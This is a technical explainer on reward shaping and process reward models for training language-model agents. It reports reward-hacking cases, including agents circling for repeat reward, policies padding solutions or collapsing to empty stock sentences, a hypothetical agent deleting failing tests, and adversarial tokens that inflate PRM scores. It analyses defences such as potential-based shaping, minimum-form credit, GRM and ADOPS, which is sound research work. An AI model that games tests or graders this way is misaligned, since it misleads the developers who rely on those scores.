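The problem is much older than language-model agents. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, according to their account quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

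OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average.

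In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a similar case from the strategy game StarCraft II. The designers of a training environment rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One race's shields grow back. Agents that could have destroyed these units let the shields recover and then damaged the shields again.

A fourth example, from the dungeon game NetHack, is less clear-cut. Winning requires descending through about 50 levels, retrieving an amulet and returning to the surface, which is so rare that researchers usually train agents on the in-game score. Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition "learned to 'camp'" on early levels and kill monsters there. However, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that hand-coded bots took the top three places.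 The winner stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8, according to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024). Its programmers, rather than a training process, had done the optimising. Staying near the surface was sensible because it protected weak characters and the competition ranked entries by median score when nobody won. Staying there also probably contributed to the many deaths by starvation.

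Winning NetHack earns far more points than camping. Hambro and colleagues put the average winning human run at 6.98 million points, while the best bot's median was 5,300. No bot came close to winning, so in practice their scores depended on the points available on early levels.

In each of these environments, something let the agent earn the same reward again: the return leg of the circle, the reappearing targets, the regrowing shields, or the supply of monsters. A designer could try to block each source separately, but a more general solution is to subtract the reward the agent has earned since leaving a state whenever it returns to that state.

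### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published this solution in 1999. They assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is meant to estimate how promising the state is. When the agent moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, it receives the additional reward

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which training multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted sum is

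$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The intermediate potentials each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving only the first and last. If the final potential $\Phi(s_T)$ is zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every attempt at the same task therefore receives the same total from shaping, which leaves their ranking under the outcome reward unchanged.

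For the bug-fixing agent, let the potential be the share of visible tests that pass, and set $\gamma = 1$. Six of ten tests pass at the start.

| Event | Potential before | Potential after | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edit makes two more tests pass | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| The agent reruns the tests | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| An edit breaks three tests | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| The agent repairs everything | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
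| The agent submits | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

The step rewards add up to −0.6. An agent that reruns the tests twenty times and submits also gets −0.6 from shaping. So does an agent that deletes the four failing tests, because it gains 0.4 for the deletion and loses 1.0 on submission. With the outcome reward included, a successful fix gets 0.4 and any failure gets −0.6, so the difference is 1, as it was before shaping.

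A loop that ends at the same potential it started from adds no net bonus. Klassen shows this with a simplified bicycle problem in which each move has a reward of -1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If each forward move also gets a bonus of 3, riding one place forward and one place back yields a net reward of 1, so an agent that repeats this forever scores higher than one that reaches the goal. If the bonus instead comes from potentials that rise by 3 per place, the backward move loses the 3 that the forward move gained, and the round trip totals -2, the same as with no bonus.

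The factor $\gamma$ in the formula matters when training discounts later rewards. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent alternates between states with potentials 0 and 1. If the reward is the plain difference in potentials, the agent gets 1 and then $-1$ a step later, which is discounted to $-0.9$, so it gains 0.1 per loop. With the correct formula, it gets 0.9 and then $-1$, which is again discounted to $-0.9$, so it gains nothing.

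Klassen also gives the argument from the level of single decisions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After shaping it becomes

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The subtracted term is the same for every action available in $s$, so the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for the returns of any fixed policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a generalised version of the rule that loops must sum to zero is necessary and sufficient for this kind of guarantee. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, adds that the necessity part of the 1999 result depends on an assumption about the environment's dynamics, which later work weakened.

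*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the best policies stay the same whatever the potential function is, even if it changes during training. This makes shaping attractive when the potential comes from a language model's guess about progress, which may be wrong. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any reinforcement learning system using language model feedback should either adopt the potential-based form or justify departing from it. It notes that Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which a language model writes the reward code, don't use that form and can change the best policy if the code is wrong.

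### The condition on the final potential

The guarantee fails if developers don't set the potential to zero at the end. The total is then $O + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the agent gains by finishing in a state that merely looks good. Suppose one policy fixes 50% of bugs and finishes with 60% of visible tests passing on average. Another fixes 30% but deletes failing tests, so 100% pass. Ignoring the starting term, which is the same for both, the first policy earns 1.1 and the second earns 1.3. If the final potential is zero, they earn 0.5 and 0.3. The potential must be zero however an attempt ends, including when the agent runs out of steps.

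For a language-model agent, nearly all of the protection comes from this condition. The agent's state is the whole transcript, which only grows, so the agent never returns to an earlier state, even when it runs the same tests again. A developer could define the potential as 0.1 times the number of test runs so far, and each run would earn 0.1, as in the original faulty reward. When $\gamma = 1$, any step reward computed from the transcript can be written this way, with the running total as the potential. The agent doesn't profit from these rewards because it has to give back the whole total when it submits.

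The usual NetHack reward doesn't subtract the final score at the end. In the training environment of *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), the reward at each step is the change in the in-game score, so the rewards add up to the final score minus the initial score. The paper reports a separate measure of progress through the game because the score doesn't always track progress towards winning.

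### Shaping inside group-relative training

The cancellation that makes shaping safe also limits its benefit. If developers using GRPO add the shaping rewards into one total per attempt, every total in a group shifts by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the group's mean removes the shift. So a group whose attempts all fail still gives no training signal.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) works out the sum for GRPO, using a learned bonus for good reasoning as the potential. The potential of the question alone is zero, so the total for a complete response is the bonus on the final response. Because this bonus remains in the total, it distinguishes between attempts, but it then acts as an ordinary score for the whole response. It can change which response scores highest unless it is too small to outweigh correctness.

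Shaping is more useful when the algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that point on. With $\gamma = 1$ and a final potential of zero, that credit is $O - \Phi(s_t)$. The shaping term, $-\Phi(s_t)$, doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so it gives no action a lasting advantage, but it provides a baseline for each position. If the potential estimates the chance of success, a failed run gives −0.8 to a step taken at a potential of 0.8 and −0.1 to one taken at 0.1, so the largest penalties go to steps taken when success was still likely. TRACE's credit for tool calls, the change in estimated value, has much the same form.

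The ideal potential is the best achievable expected return from each state. Klassen points out that this potential would make learning easy. A developer who already knew it would have little need to train the agent. The benefit of an imperfect potential varies. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the effect of shaping depends on the learner's initial value estimates and on the size of the environment's own rewards. They also found that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping work better without changing the preferences the potential expresses.

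### Paying for net progress

Some systems use differences in potential without resetting them at the end. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, trained agents that inspect images with tools and must remember what they found. Each task is a graph of subgoals. A verifier marks a subgoal complete when the agent has valid evidence for it and has completed all of its prerequisites. The potential $\Phi_t$ is the weighted share of subgoals complete after step $t$, with some extra credit for retrieving the right records, and the reward for a step is the change in that share minus a charge for errors. Over an episode this adds up to

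$$R = \Phi_T - \Phi_0 - \frac{E}{|V|},$$

where $E$ is the number of erroneous actions and $|V|$ the number of subgoals. If the agent loses a subgoal's evidence and recovers it, the progress terms cancel, and it still pays for any errors along the way.

The obvious alternative, cumulative reward, gives the agent its current potential at every step. With five equal subgoals and 20 steps, a subgoal completed at step 3 and kept would add 0.2 to the total at each of 18 steps, or 3.6 overall, compared with 0.2 under the net-progress reward. Chen and colleagues compared the two on a 3-billion-parameter model. On 500 test episodes, the model completed every subgoal 25.8% of the time with net progress and 22.6% with cumulative reward (the 95% interval for the difference is 1.0 to 5.6 points). Training with no progress reward gave 23.8%, so cumulative reward did slightly worse than leaving progress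 out, although that gap is only six episodes.

The net-progress reward still gives credit for unfinished work, because the final answer is one of the subgoals and there is no separate outcome reward. Setting $\Phi_T$ to zero would remove the objective along with the distortion. Suppose a task has ten equal subgoals. A policy that always completes nine and never answers scores 0.9. A policy that finishes the task 80% of the time and completes nothing otherwise averages 0.8, so the policy that never finishes scores higher. Chen and colleagues prove that an unfinished attempt can't earn the full progress score, but that doesn't rule out this outcome. Partial credit does seem to have helped in their experiments. For a 7-billion-parameter model, replacing a final-answer reward with the graph reward, while keeping the same update method, raised full completion from 53.5% to 60.0%.

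### Sum, mean, last step and minimum

PRMs usually score each step on its own merits, without reference to a potential, so developers also have to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose an agent attempts the bug twice, and a PRM gives each step the score shown in parentheses. In the short attempt, the agent reads the faulty function (0.7), edits it (0.8) and runs the tests (0.9), which fixes the bug. In the long attempt, it makes a careless edit (0.3), rereads files eight times (0.9 each) and writes a confident closing summary (0.95) without fixing the bug.

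| Rule | Short attempt | Long attempt | Effect of one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.40 | 8.45 | Raises the result if the step scores above 0 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.85 | Raises the result if the step scores above the current mean |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 | Replaces the result with its own score |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.30 | Can lower the result but never raise it |

Adding up step scores rewards almost any padding. Taking the mean removes the reward for length itself, but the agent can still dilute its careless edit with easy, high-scoring steps. Scoring only the last step ignores the intermediate work and encourages a good closing summary. In this pair, only taking the minimum gives the attempt that worked the higher score.

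Padding can occur even when the score accounts for excess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques of answers, with a process reward for resembling human critiques. At first the reward measured recall, the share of the human points that the model covered, and the model produced too many critiques. The researchers also tried F1, which combines recall with the share of the model's points that match human ones, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Responses grew very long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. Presumably each copy of a matching critique counted as another match. The researchers then instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

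Multiplying the scores, another common rule, penalises length because every score below 1 shrinks the product. The short attempt gets 0.50 and the long one 0.12. The geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ scores, corrects for length and ranks the long attempt slightly higher, at 0.81 against 0.80.

Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, compared these two rules on fixed sets of 32 solutions to mathematics problems. Deleting one step from a solution, rescoring it and returning it to the set changed which solution was selected 9.6 percentage points more often, on average, under the product than under the geometric mean. The rate was higher under the product for all 14 combinations of scorer and benchmark. But the choice of rule had little effect on accuracy. With one scorer, the two rules selected different solutions on 216 of 500 problems and got 372 and 369 right. As in Lightman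 and colleagues' ranking experiment, though, no policy was adapting to the scores.

### Minimum-form credit assignment

When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its worst step. When they train on the same PRM, they usually add the scores up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame this mismatch for much of the reward hacking seen in training with PRMs. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. If step $w$ has the lowest score among $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the credit for step $t$ is

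$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w.\end{cases}$$

Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, because those steps led to it, and later steps get nothing. In the long attempt above, the careless edit is the worst step and comes first, so its credit is 0.3 and the rereading gets zero. Under summation, the edit's credit would be 8.45, because the scores of all later steps would be added to its own.

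In practice, PURE replaces each score with a weighted version,

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i,$$

and then adds the results as usual. A small $\tau$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At $\tau = 0.1$, the value used in training, the short attempt gets about 0.74 and the long one about 0.31, close to their minimums of 0.7 and 0.3. The sum can no longer grow with the number of steps.

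Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on OpenAI's human step labels and used it to train three small Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they summed the step scores as usual, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. One of their examples suggests that the PRM's high scores for planning contributed to the collapse. The response began with three planning steps, which the PRM scored well, followed by six solution steps that contained errors. Summation made the planning steps more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely, which teaches a model to plan without solving the problem. Using the minimum step score instead of the sum made every step less likely, especially the first wrong one.

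With the minimum and no checks of the final answer, the same model averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on final-answer checks alone, and it needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. These figures are for the best saved checkpoint. Training on the PRM alone also failed eventually. At step 270, the process reward kept rising while correct answers fell sharply. The team saw this in every PRM-only run.

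Adding final-answer checks for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of that improvement came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four, the average was about 46.0 with the checks and 45.4 without. The mixed reward had the best average for all three models, so its advantage is probably real, but for this model it looks smaller than the rise in the average suggests. The stability is stronger evidence for including some answer checks than the higher average is.

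Using the minimum step score instead of the sum creates a bias towards responses with few steps, because each extra step is another chance to get a low score that no later step can make up for. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution has a 65% chance of containing at least one, compared with 10% for a one-step answer. Cheng and colleagues saw models collapse to a single very long step, but they attribute this to a baseline that penalised responses with more steps, which they changed to fix the problem. They also saw a model collapse to giving replies such as "Thank you", which the PRM scored highly.

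Padding can also return if the final-answer check rewards it. In a run with doubled process rewards, the answer checker began to accept some long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these responses a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model learned kinds of repetition that the repetition detector missed.

### Making the step scores cancel

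Forbes and colleagues take the opposite approach to PURE. They keep the sum and adjust the PRM scores so that they can't change which attempt is best. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) adapt two methods from earlier work on shaping. The simpler one, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts the attempt's mean score from every step:

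$$F'_t = F_t - \bar F, \qquad \sum_t F'_t = 0.$$

In the long attempt, the mean step score is 0.845. Subtracting it leaves −0.545 for the careless edit, +0.055 for each rereading and +0.105 for the closing summary, which add up to zero. The short attempt's scores also add up to zero. Whatever scores the PRM gives the steps, the total for each attempt equals its outcome reward, so padding can't make a failed attempt score higher than a successful one.

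This guarantee applies to an attempt's total reward, not to the sums used by an algorithm that credits each step only with later rewards. Suppose an agent has taken ten steps, each scored 0.5. It can finish the repair with one more step scored 0.5, or pad with ten steps scored 0.9 and fail. If it finishes, the mean score is 0.5 and the rewards still to come are $1 + 0 = 1$. If it pads, the mean rises to 0.7 and the rewards still to come are $10 \times (0.9 - 0.7) = 2$. Padding also lowers the ten earlier rewards by 2 in total, which brings the attempt's total to zero, but an algorithm that counts only later rewards leaves out that loss. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because the shaping rewards still to come add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$ whatever the agent does.

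The other method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), adjusts rewards only where PRM scores would change the ranking of right and wrong attempts. It raises correct attempts that fall short of a reference PRM total to that total, and caps wrong ones just below the reference plus 1. If the reference is 3, a correct attempt with a PRM total of 1 is raised to 3, and the outcome reward of 1 brings it to 4. A wrong attempt with a PRM total of 8.45 drops to just under 4.

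Forbes and colleagues compared both methods with the raw scores and with Delta, a 2024 method by Gao and colleagues that uses differences between neighbouring steps' scores. They used VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 model-written answers to 5,750 questions, with each line of reasoning labelled 1 or −1. For each question, they found the answer with the highest combined reward and checked which answers matched it. The table gives shares of all answers.

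| Reward | Correct, top total | Correct, below top | Wrong, top total | Wrong, below top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

Under the original reward, about three in ten of the top-scoring answers were wrong. The 44.8% is less clearly a sign of harm, because it includes correct answers that ranked below another correct answer with more approved lines. Ranking them this way rewards padding but doesn't make the final answer worse. Delta almost eliminated this effect but ranked more wrong answers first. The paper doesn't report separately on questions that had no correct answer in the dataset, where a wrong answer with a positive total would rank first because there was no correct answer to compete with it.

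The zeros for GRM follow from its formula, which makes each total equal the outcome reward. The analysis shows that the raw labels contain an incentive to prefer some wrong answers and that both corrections remove it from the ranking. Because the analysis examined a dataset and didn't train a policy, it doesn't measure how far a policy would follow that incentive or how well one would learn under the corrected rewards.

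### Limits of a preserved optimum

Potential-based shaping, GRM and ADOPS all preserve the ranking set by the outcome reward, including its mistakes. They close the gap $O - S$ but leave $T - O$ unchanged, so a patch that passes the hidden tests with special cases still earns as much as a real repair. They can even discard useful information, because a PRM that correctly marked down the special cases could no longer make the real repair earn more than the special-cased patch.

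Training also stops long before a language model reaches the best possible policy. While every attempt in a group is failing, ADOPS leaves the differences between PRM scores below its cap unchanged, so a padded failure can still score higher than a shorter one and become more likely. Potential-based shaping has a similar weakness if the algorithm counts rewards only a few steps ahead. Deleting the failing tests earns 0.4 immediately, and the deduction of 1.0 comes only on submission. An agent trained this way for a limited time may learn to delete tests, even though a fully trained agent whose rewards were counted over the whole attempt would gain nothing by it.

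## Learned models that grade each step

When a process reward model (PRM) grades each step, the accuracy of its scores depends on what it learned to predict and on how closely the policy's current output resembles the PRM's training examples. Changing how the scores add up doesn't make any single score more accurate.

Developers usually start from an existing language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score, and train it on solutions with labelled steps. If a step has label $y$ and the model predicts $q$, both between 0 and 1, a common loss for that step is

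$$-y\log q-(1-y)\log(1-q).$$

Over many steps, this loss is lowest when $q$ equals the average label among all the steps that the model can't tell apart. Suppose 90% of the neatly written steps in the training data are correct, and the model can't follow the algebra well enough to identify the incorrect ones. It then minimizes the loss by scoring every neat step 0.9. Those scores are right on average for the training data, but a policy trained on them can get 0.9 for a step just by writing it neatly.

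### What the labels leave out

Human step labels like those of Lightman and colleagues locate the first mistake in a solution but contain much less about the steps after it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, discarded every step after the first error from their automatically labelled data, because an error makes the validity of later steps irrelevant. That is reasonable for a proof, but an agent may spend the rest of its attempt recovering from a mistake, and the training data for such a PRM contains few examples of recovery.

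To label steps automatically, Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, collected about 500,000 mathematics problems, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and had a model finish each solution eight times from every step. A step's "soft" label is the share of its eight continuations that reached the right answer. Its "hard" label is 1 if at least one did and 0 otherwise.

Both labels depend on the model that finishes the solutions. If a wrong step still leaves that model a 20% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one of eight continuations succeeds 83% of the time, and the hard label is "correct". If a sound step on a difficult problem leaves only a 5% chance, all eight fail 66% of the time, and the hard label is "wrong". Requiring more successes reduces the first error but increases the second. When Zhang and colleagues tried stricter thresholds, the resulting PRMs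 performed worse.

Researchers disagree about how often wrong reasoning leads to a right answer. Zhang and colleagues checked solutions with correct answers by hand and found errors in a substantial share of them, and the share grew with problem difficulty. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found such cases extremely rare on MATH-500, and argues that invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right answer by luck when so many answers are possible. Its checker was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have missed errors that a person would catch. MATH-500 is also easier than the olympiad problems on which Zhang and colleagues found the most errors, so both findings could be right.

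Zhang and colleagues compared sources of labels by training PRMs on each and testing them in two ways. ProcessBench, a benchmark with human-marked errors, measures whether a PRM can find the first mistake in a solution. The other test measures accuracy when the PRM picks the best of eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Error-finding score (F1) | Accuracy picking from eight |
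|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The PRMs rank in the opposite order on the two tests. The differences in the last column are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of these PRMs. But the reversal has a plausible cause. The test of picking solutions checks only the final answer, so a PRM loses accuracy if it marks down a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. A developer who selects PRMs by this test could therefore choose one that is worse at finding errors.

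Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the examples where the judge and the continuations agreed on the error's location. This removed about 60% of the data, yet the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. They also used this filter to build Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5 on error-finding, the highest score among the open PRMs of its size that they tested. Many later experiments use this model.

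### Estimating success and detecting errors

A PRM trained on continuations estimates the chance of eventual success, while one trained on human correctness labels estimates whether a step contains a mistake. For the bug-fixing agent, these estimates can differ a lot. A careless edit that the agent can easily repair hardly changes the chance of success, so an error detector penalizes it much more than a success estimator does. Opening an unrelated file isn't a mistake, so an error detector can give it a high score every time, while a success estimator would predict no increase in the chance of a fix.

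Strong training pressure from an error detector favours a policy that avoids saying or doing anything that could be wrong, while the same pressure from a success estimator favours text that resembles successful attempts. The two also need different ways of combining step scores. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last step's score for a success estimator, since it already reflects the whole solution, and the minimum or product of the step scores for an error detector.

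Agent developers mostly choose success estimators. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, point out that an agent can undo a bad click with the browser's back button. A good action can also look like a detour, as when an agent leaves the page where it has to post a comment in order to log in first. Their PRM learns to predict both the chance of success after each action and the change in that chance since the previous action. If $q_t$ is the prediction after action $t$ and $\hat Q_t$ the estimated chance of success, its loss is

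$$\tfrac12\,(q_t-\hat Q_t)^2+\beta\,\big[(q_t-q_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})\big]^2.$$

The second term penalises errors in the differences between neighbouring steps' scores. A PRM that overrates every step of an attempt by 0.2 has no error in that term, while one that overrates only one step does. Xi and colleagues estimate $\hat Q_t$ from whole attempts and the PRM's current predictions, without running extra continuations from each step. On their three test domains, labelling steps with such continuations used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens and produced PRMs that ranged from slightly to clearly worse.

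### How scores respond to edited solutions

Researchers can test what a PRM measures by editing a solution and checking whether the score changes when it should. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) made eight kinds of edit to solutions from ProcessBench. Four changed only the wording or order within steps, so the score should have stayed the same. The other four broke the link between question and solution or added a false assumption, so the score should have fallen sharply. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is an error detector, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which is a success estimator. The table gives the average change in score for six of the edits.

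| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs correctly ignored changes of wording. Qwen's PRM caught most wrong numbers and added assumptions, though many solutions with a false assumption kept their high scores. Skywork's PRM was worse at catching both. The result for unrelated questions is unclear because, according to the paper's text, Skywork's scores dropped by about 0.8 and Qwen's hardly moved, which doesn't match the averages. Removing the question is a less clean test, since a PRM can still check the arithmetic without it. But Qwen's scores dropped by only 0.07 when the question was removed, which suggests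 that they depend little on whether the solution answers what was asked.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, adding 100 optimised tokens to eight solutions raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the average for eight other flawed solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork PRM was much more resistant, and the search failed against Qwen's PRM. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that minimum scoring protected it, because tokens that raised one step's score lowered the scores of other steps.

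*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions, using edits that leave the final answer unchanged. The edits added redundant steps, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or inserted confident words such as "clearly". The paper then measured how much the correlation between score and correctness fell.

| PRM | Correlation before | Fall after adding steps | Fall after reordering |
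|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 |

RLHFlow looks robust only because its scores already had little relation to correctness. Adding redundant steps raised the score from Qwen's PRM by more than a tenth on 47.6% of the solutions. This is compatible with the small effect of longer wording in Tiwari and colleagues' test, because PRMs score each step, so extra words within a step don't add another score. Confident words had little effect on any PRM's correlation, which fell by at most 0.02.

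The reordering results may overstate the problem. When three annotators checked a sample of the edited solutions, they judged the reasoning intact in only 88.7% of the reordered ones. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid solutions they found, but if any remained, a PRM would be penalized for correctly marking down their broken reasoning.

They also tried three simple ways of detecting the edits on Math-Shepherd. Checking for unusually high scores found almost nothing, because the edited solutions scored within the normal range. Correcting for length helped detect added steps but not reordering. Taking the lower of the PRM's score and a general language model's score worked best, but its detection rates were still modest.

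### Training a policy on PRM scores

Edited solutions can reveal a PRM's weaknesses, but not whether a policy will learn to exploit them during training. To test this, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition. The only reward was a PRM score, which came from the small Skywork PRM in one run and from Qwen's PRM in the other.

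With Skywork's PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4%. The policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had collapsed to a single response: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence contains no error for an error detector to penalise. With minimum scoring, any further step could only lower the result. Cheng and colleagues had seen a similar collapse to "Thank you" in their training runs. Qwen's PRM had the best error-finding score among PRMs of its size and had resisted the search for adversarial tokens, yet it was the one whose reward the policy maximised within 100 steps. Neither test checked whether the PRM would give a high score to a response with no mathematics in it.

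Skywork's failure is harder to interpret, since the policy was at least attempting the problems. To find out how much of the higher reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy solve AIME 2025 problems, then had another model rephrase the solutions without changing the mathematics. If the higher reward had come from better reasoning, rephrasing should not have changed the scores.

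| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The researchers attribute this share to style and call the other 57% a content component. That component can't be a gain in correctness, because accuracy on the training problems had barely changed. The PRM may have been rewarding a solution's length, order or general plan, which rephrasing preserves. The experiment also lacks scores for rephrased solutions from before training. But in the earlier test, rephrasing lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, so rewording alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.169.

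Tiwari and colleagues' experiment shows that a PRM's score can rise to 0.8 or 1.0 without any improvement in the answers, but it doesn't show that a PRM would have held back a policy able to solve the problems. They didn't train a comparison model on final answers, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model may have been unable to learn to solve more problems under any reward. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so 3 to 4% accuracy is about one problem. Cheng and colleagues' PRM-only training improved a 7-billion-parameter model considerably before the training failed.

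*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) used an even smaller model of 0.5 billion parameters, but much easier problems. Models trained only on process rewards often contradicted themselves, writing steps that looked plausible individually but didn't fit together. Giving the outcome a weight of just 10% cut the deviation in solution length from 6.49 to 3.49, and models trained on mixed rewards made fewer severe errors.

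Tiwari and colleagues recommend adversarial training as a defence, which means adding edited solutions like theirs to the PRM's training data with the correct labels. They didn't test it, but it should help with known weaknesses, such as added assumptions. It might not have stopped Qwen's PRM from scoring the empty sentence at 1.0, because none of their eight edits resembles that sentence. They also recommend a trial run of reinforcement learning before developers rely on a PRM. A trial run would have revealed the problem with the empty sentence within 100 steps.

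### Falling success in an agent task

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) measured the same divergence on a task the agent could already do. His framework is also called AgentPRM but is separate from the one by Xi and colleagues. He used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has up to 30 actions to do a household job such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Both the policy and the PRM were based on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The PRM learned to predict the average outcome of all recorded attempts in which the agent took the same action in the same situation.

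With a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate rose to 82% but began to fall towards 70% after 400 training steps, while the PRM's score kept rising. In this experiment, unlike the AIME one, training on a PRM's scores took away an ability that the agent had.

The score rose on validation tasks too, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady improvement. Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them, but all their scores kept rising. PRMs that learn from the same kind of attempts can easily share the same errors. Only the success rate showed the decline, and he notes that it is difficult to measure at scale.

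Choudhury suggests that such failures may occur because the policy drifts too far from the attempts the PRM was trained on, or because those attempts were too few for the PRM to generalise. Training the PRM on new attempts from the current policy addresses both problems. In each round of his full method, the current policy makes 10,000 attempts, a PRM trains on them, and the policy then trains on that PRM's scores with a penalty for moving away from its previous version.

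| Policy | Success rate on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|
| Start | 64.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% |

Within each round, success levelled off as the policy moved beyond what the PRM had learned, and retraining the PRM allowed further gains. The largest gain came in round 2, when the PRM had more successful attempts to learn from. This is good evidence that fresh attempts help, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of newer attempts from the effect of having more of them.

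Developers also have to retrain the PRM often enough to keep up with changes in the policy. The drop from 82% to 70% happened between PRM updates, so they still need some measure of real success to know when to stop each round. Choudhury's method uses such a measure to choose the best policy at the end. In ALFWorld, the game reports whether the agent succeeded, but a company whose agent edits customers' code may have no equivalent.

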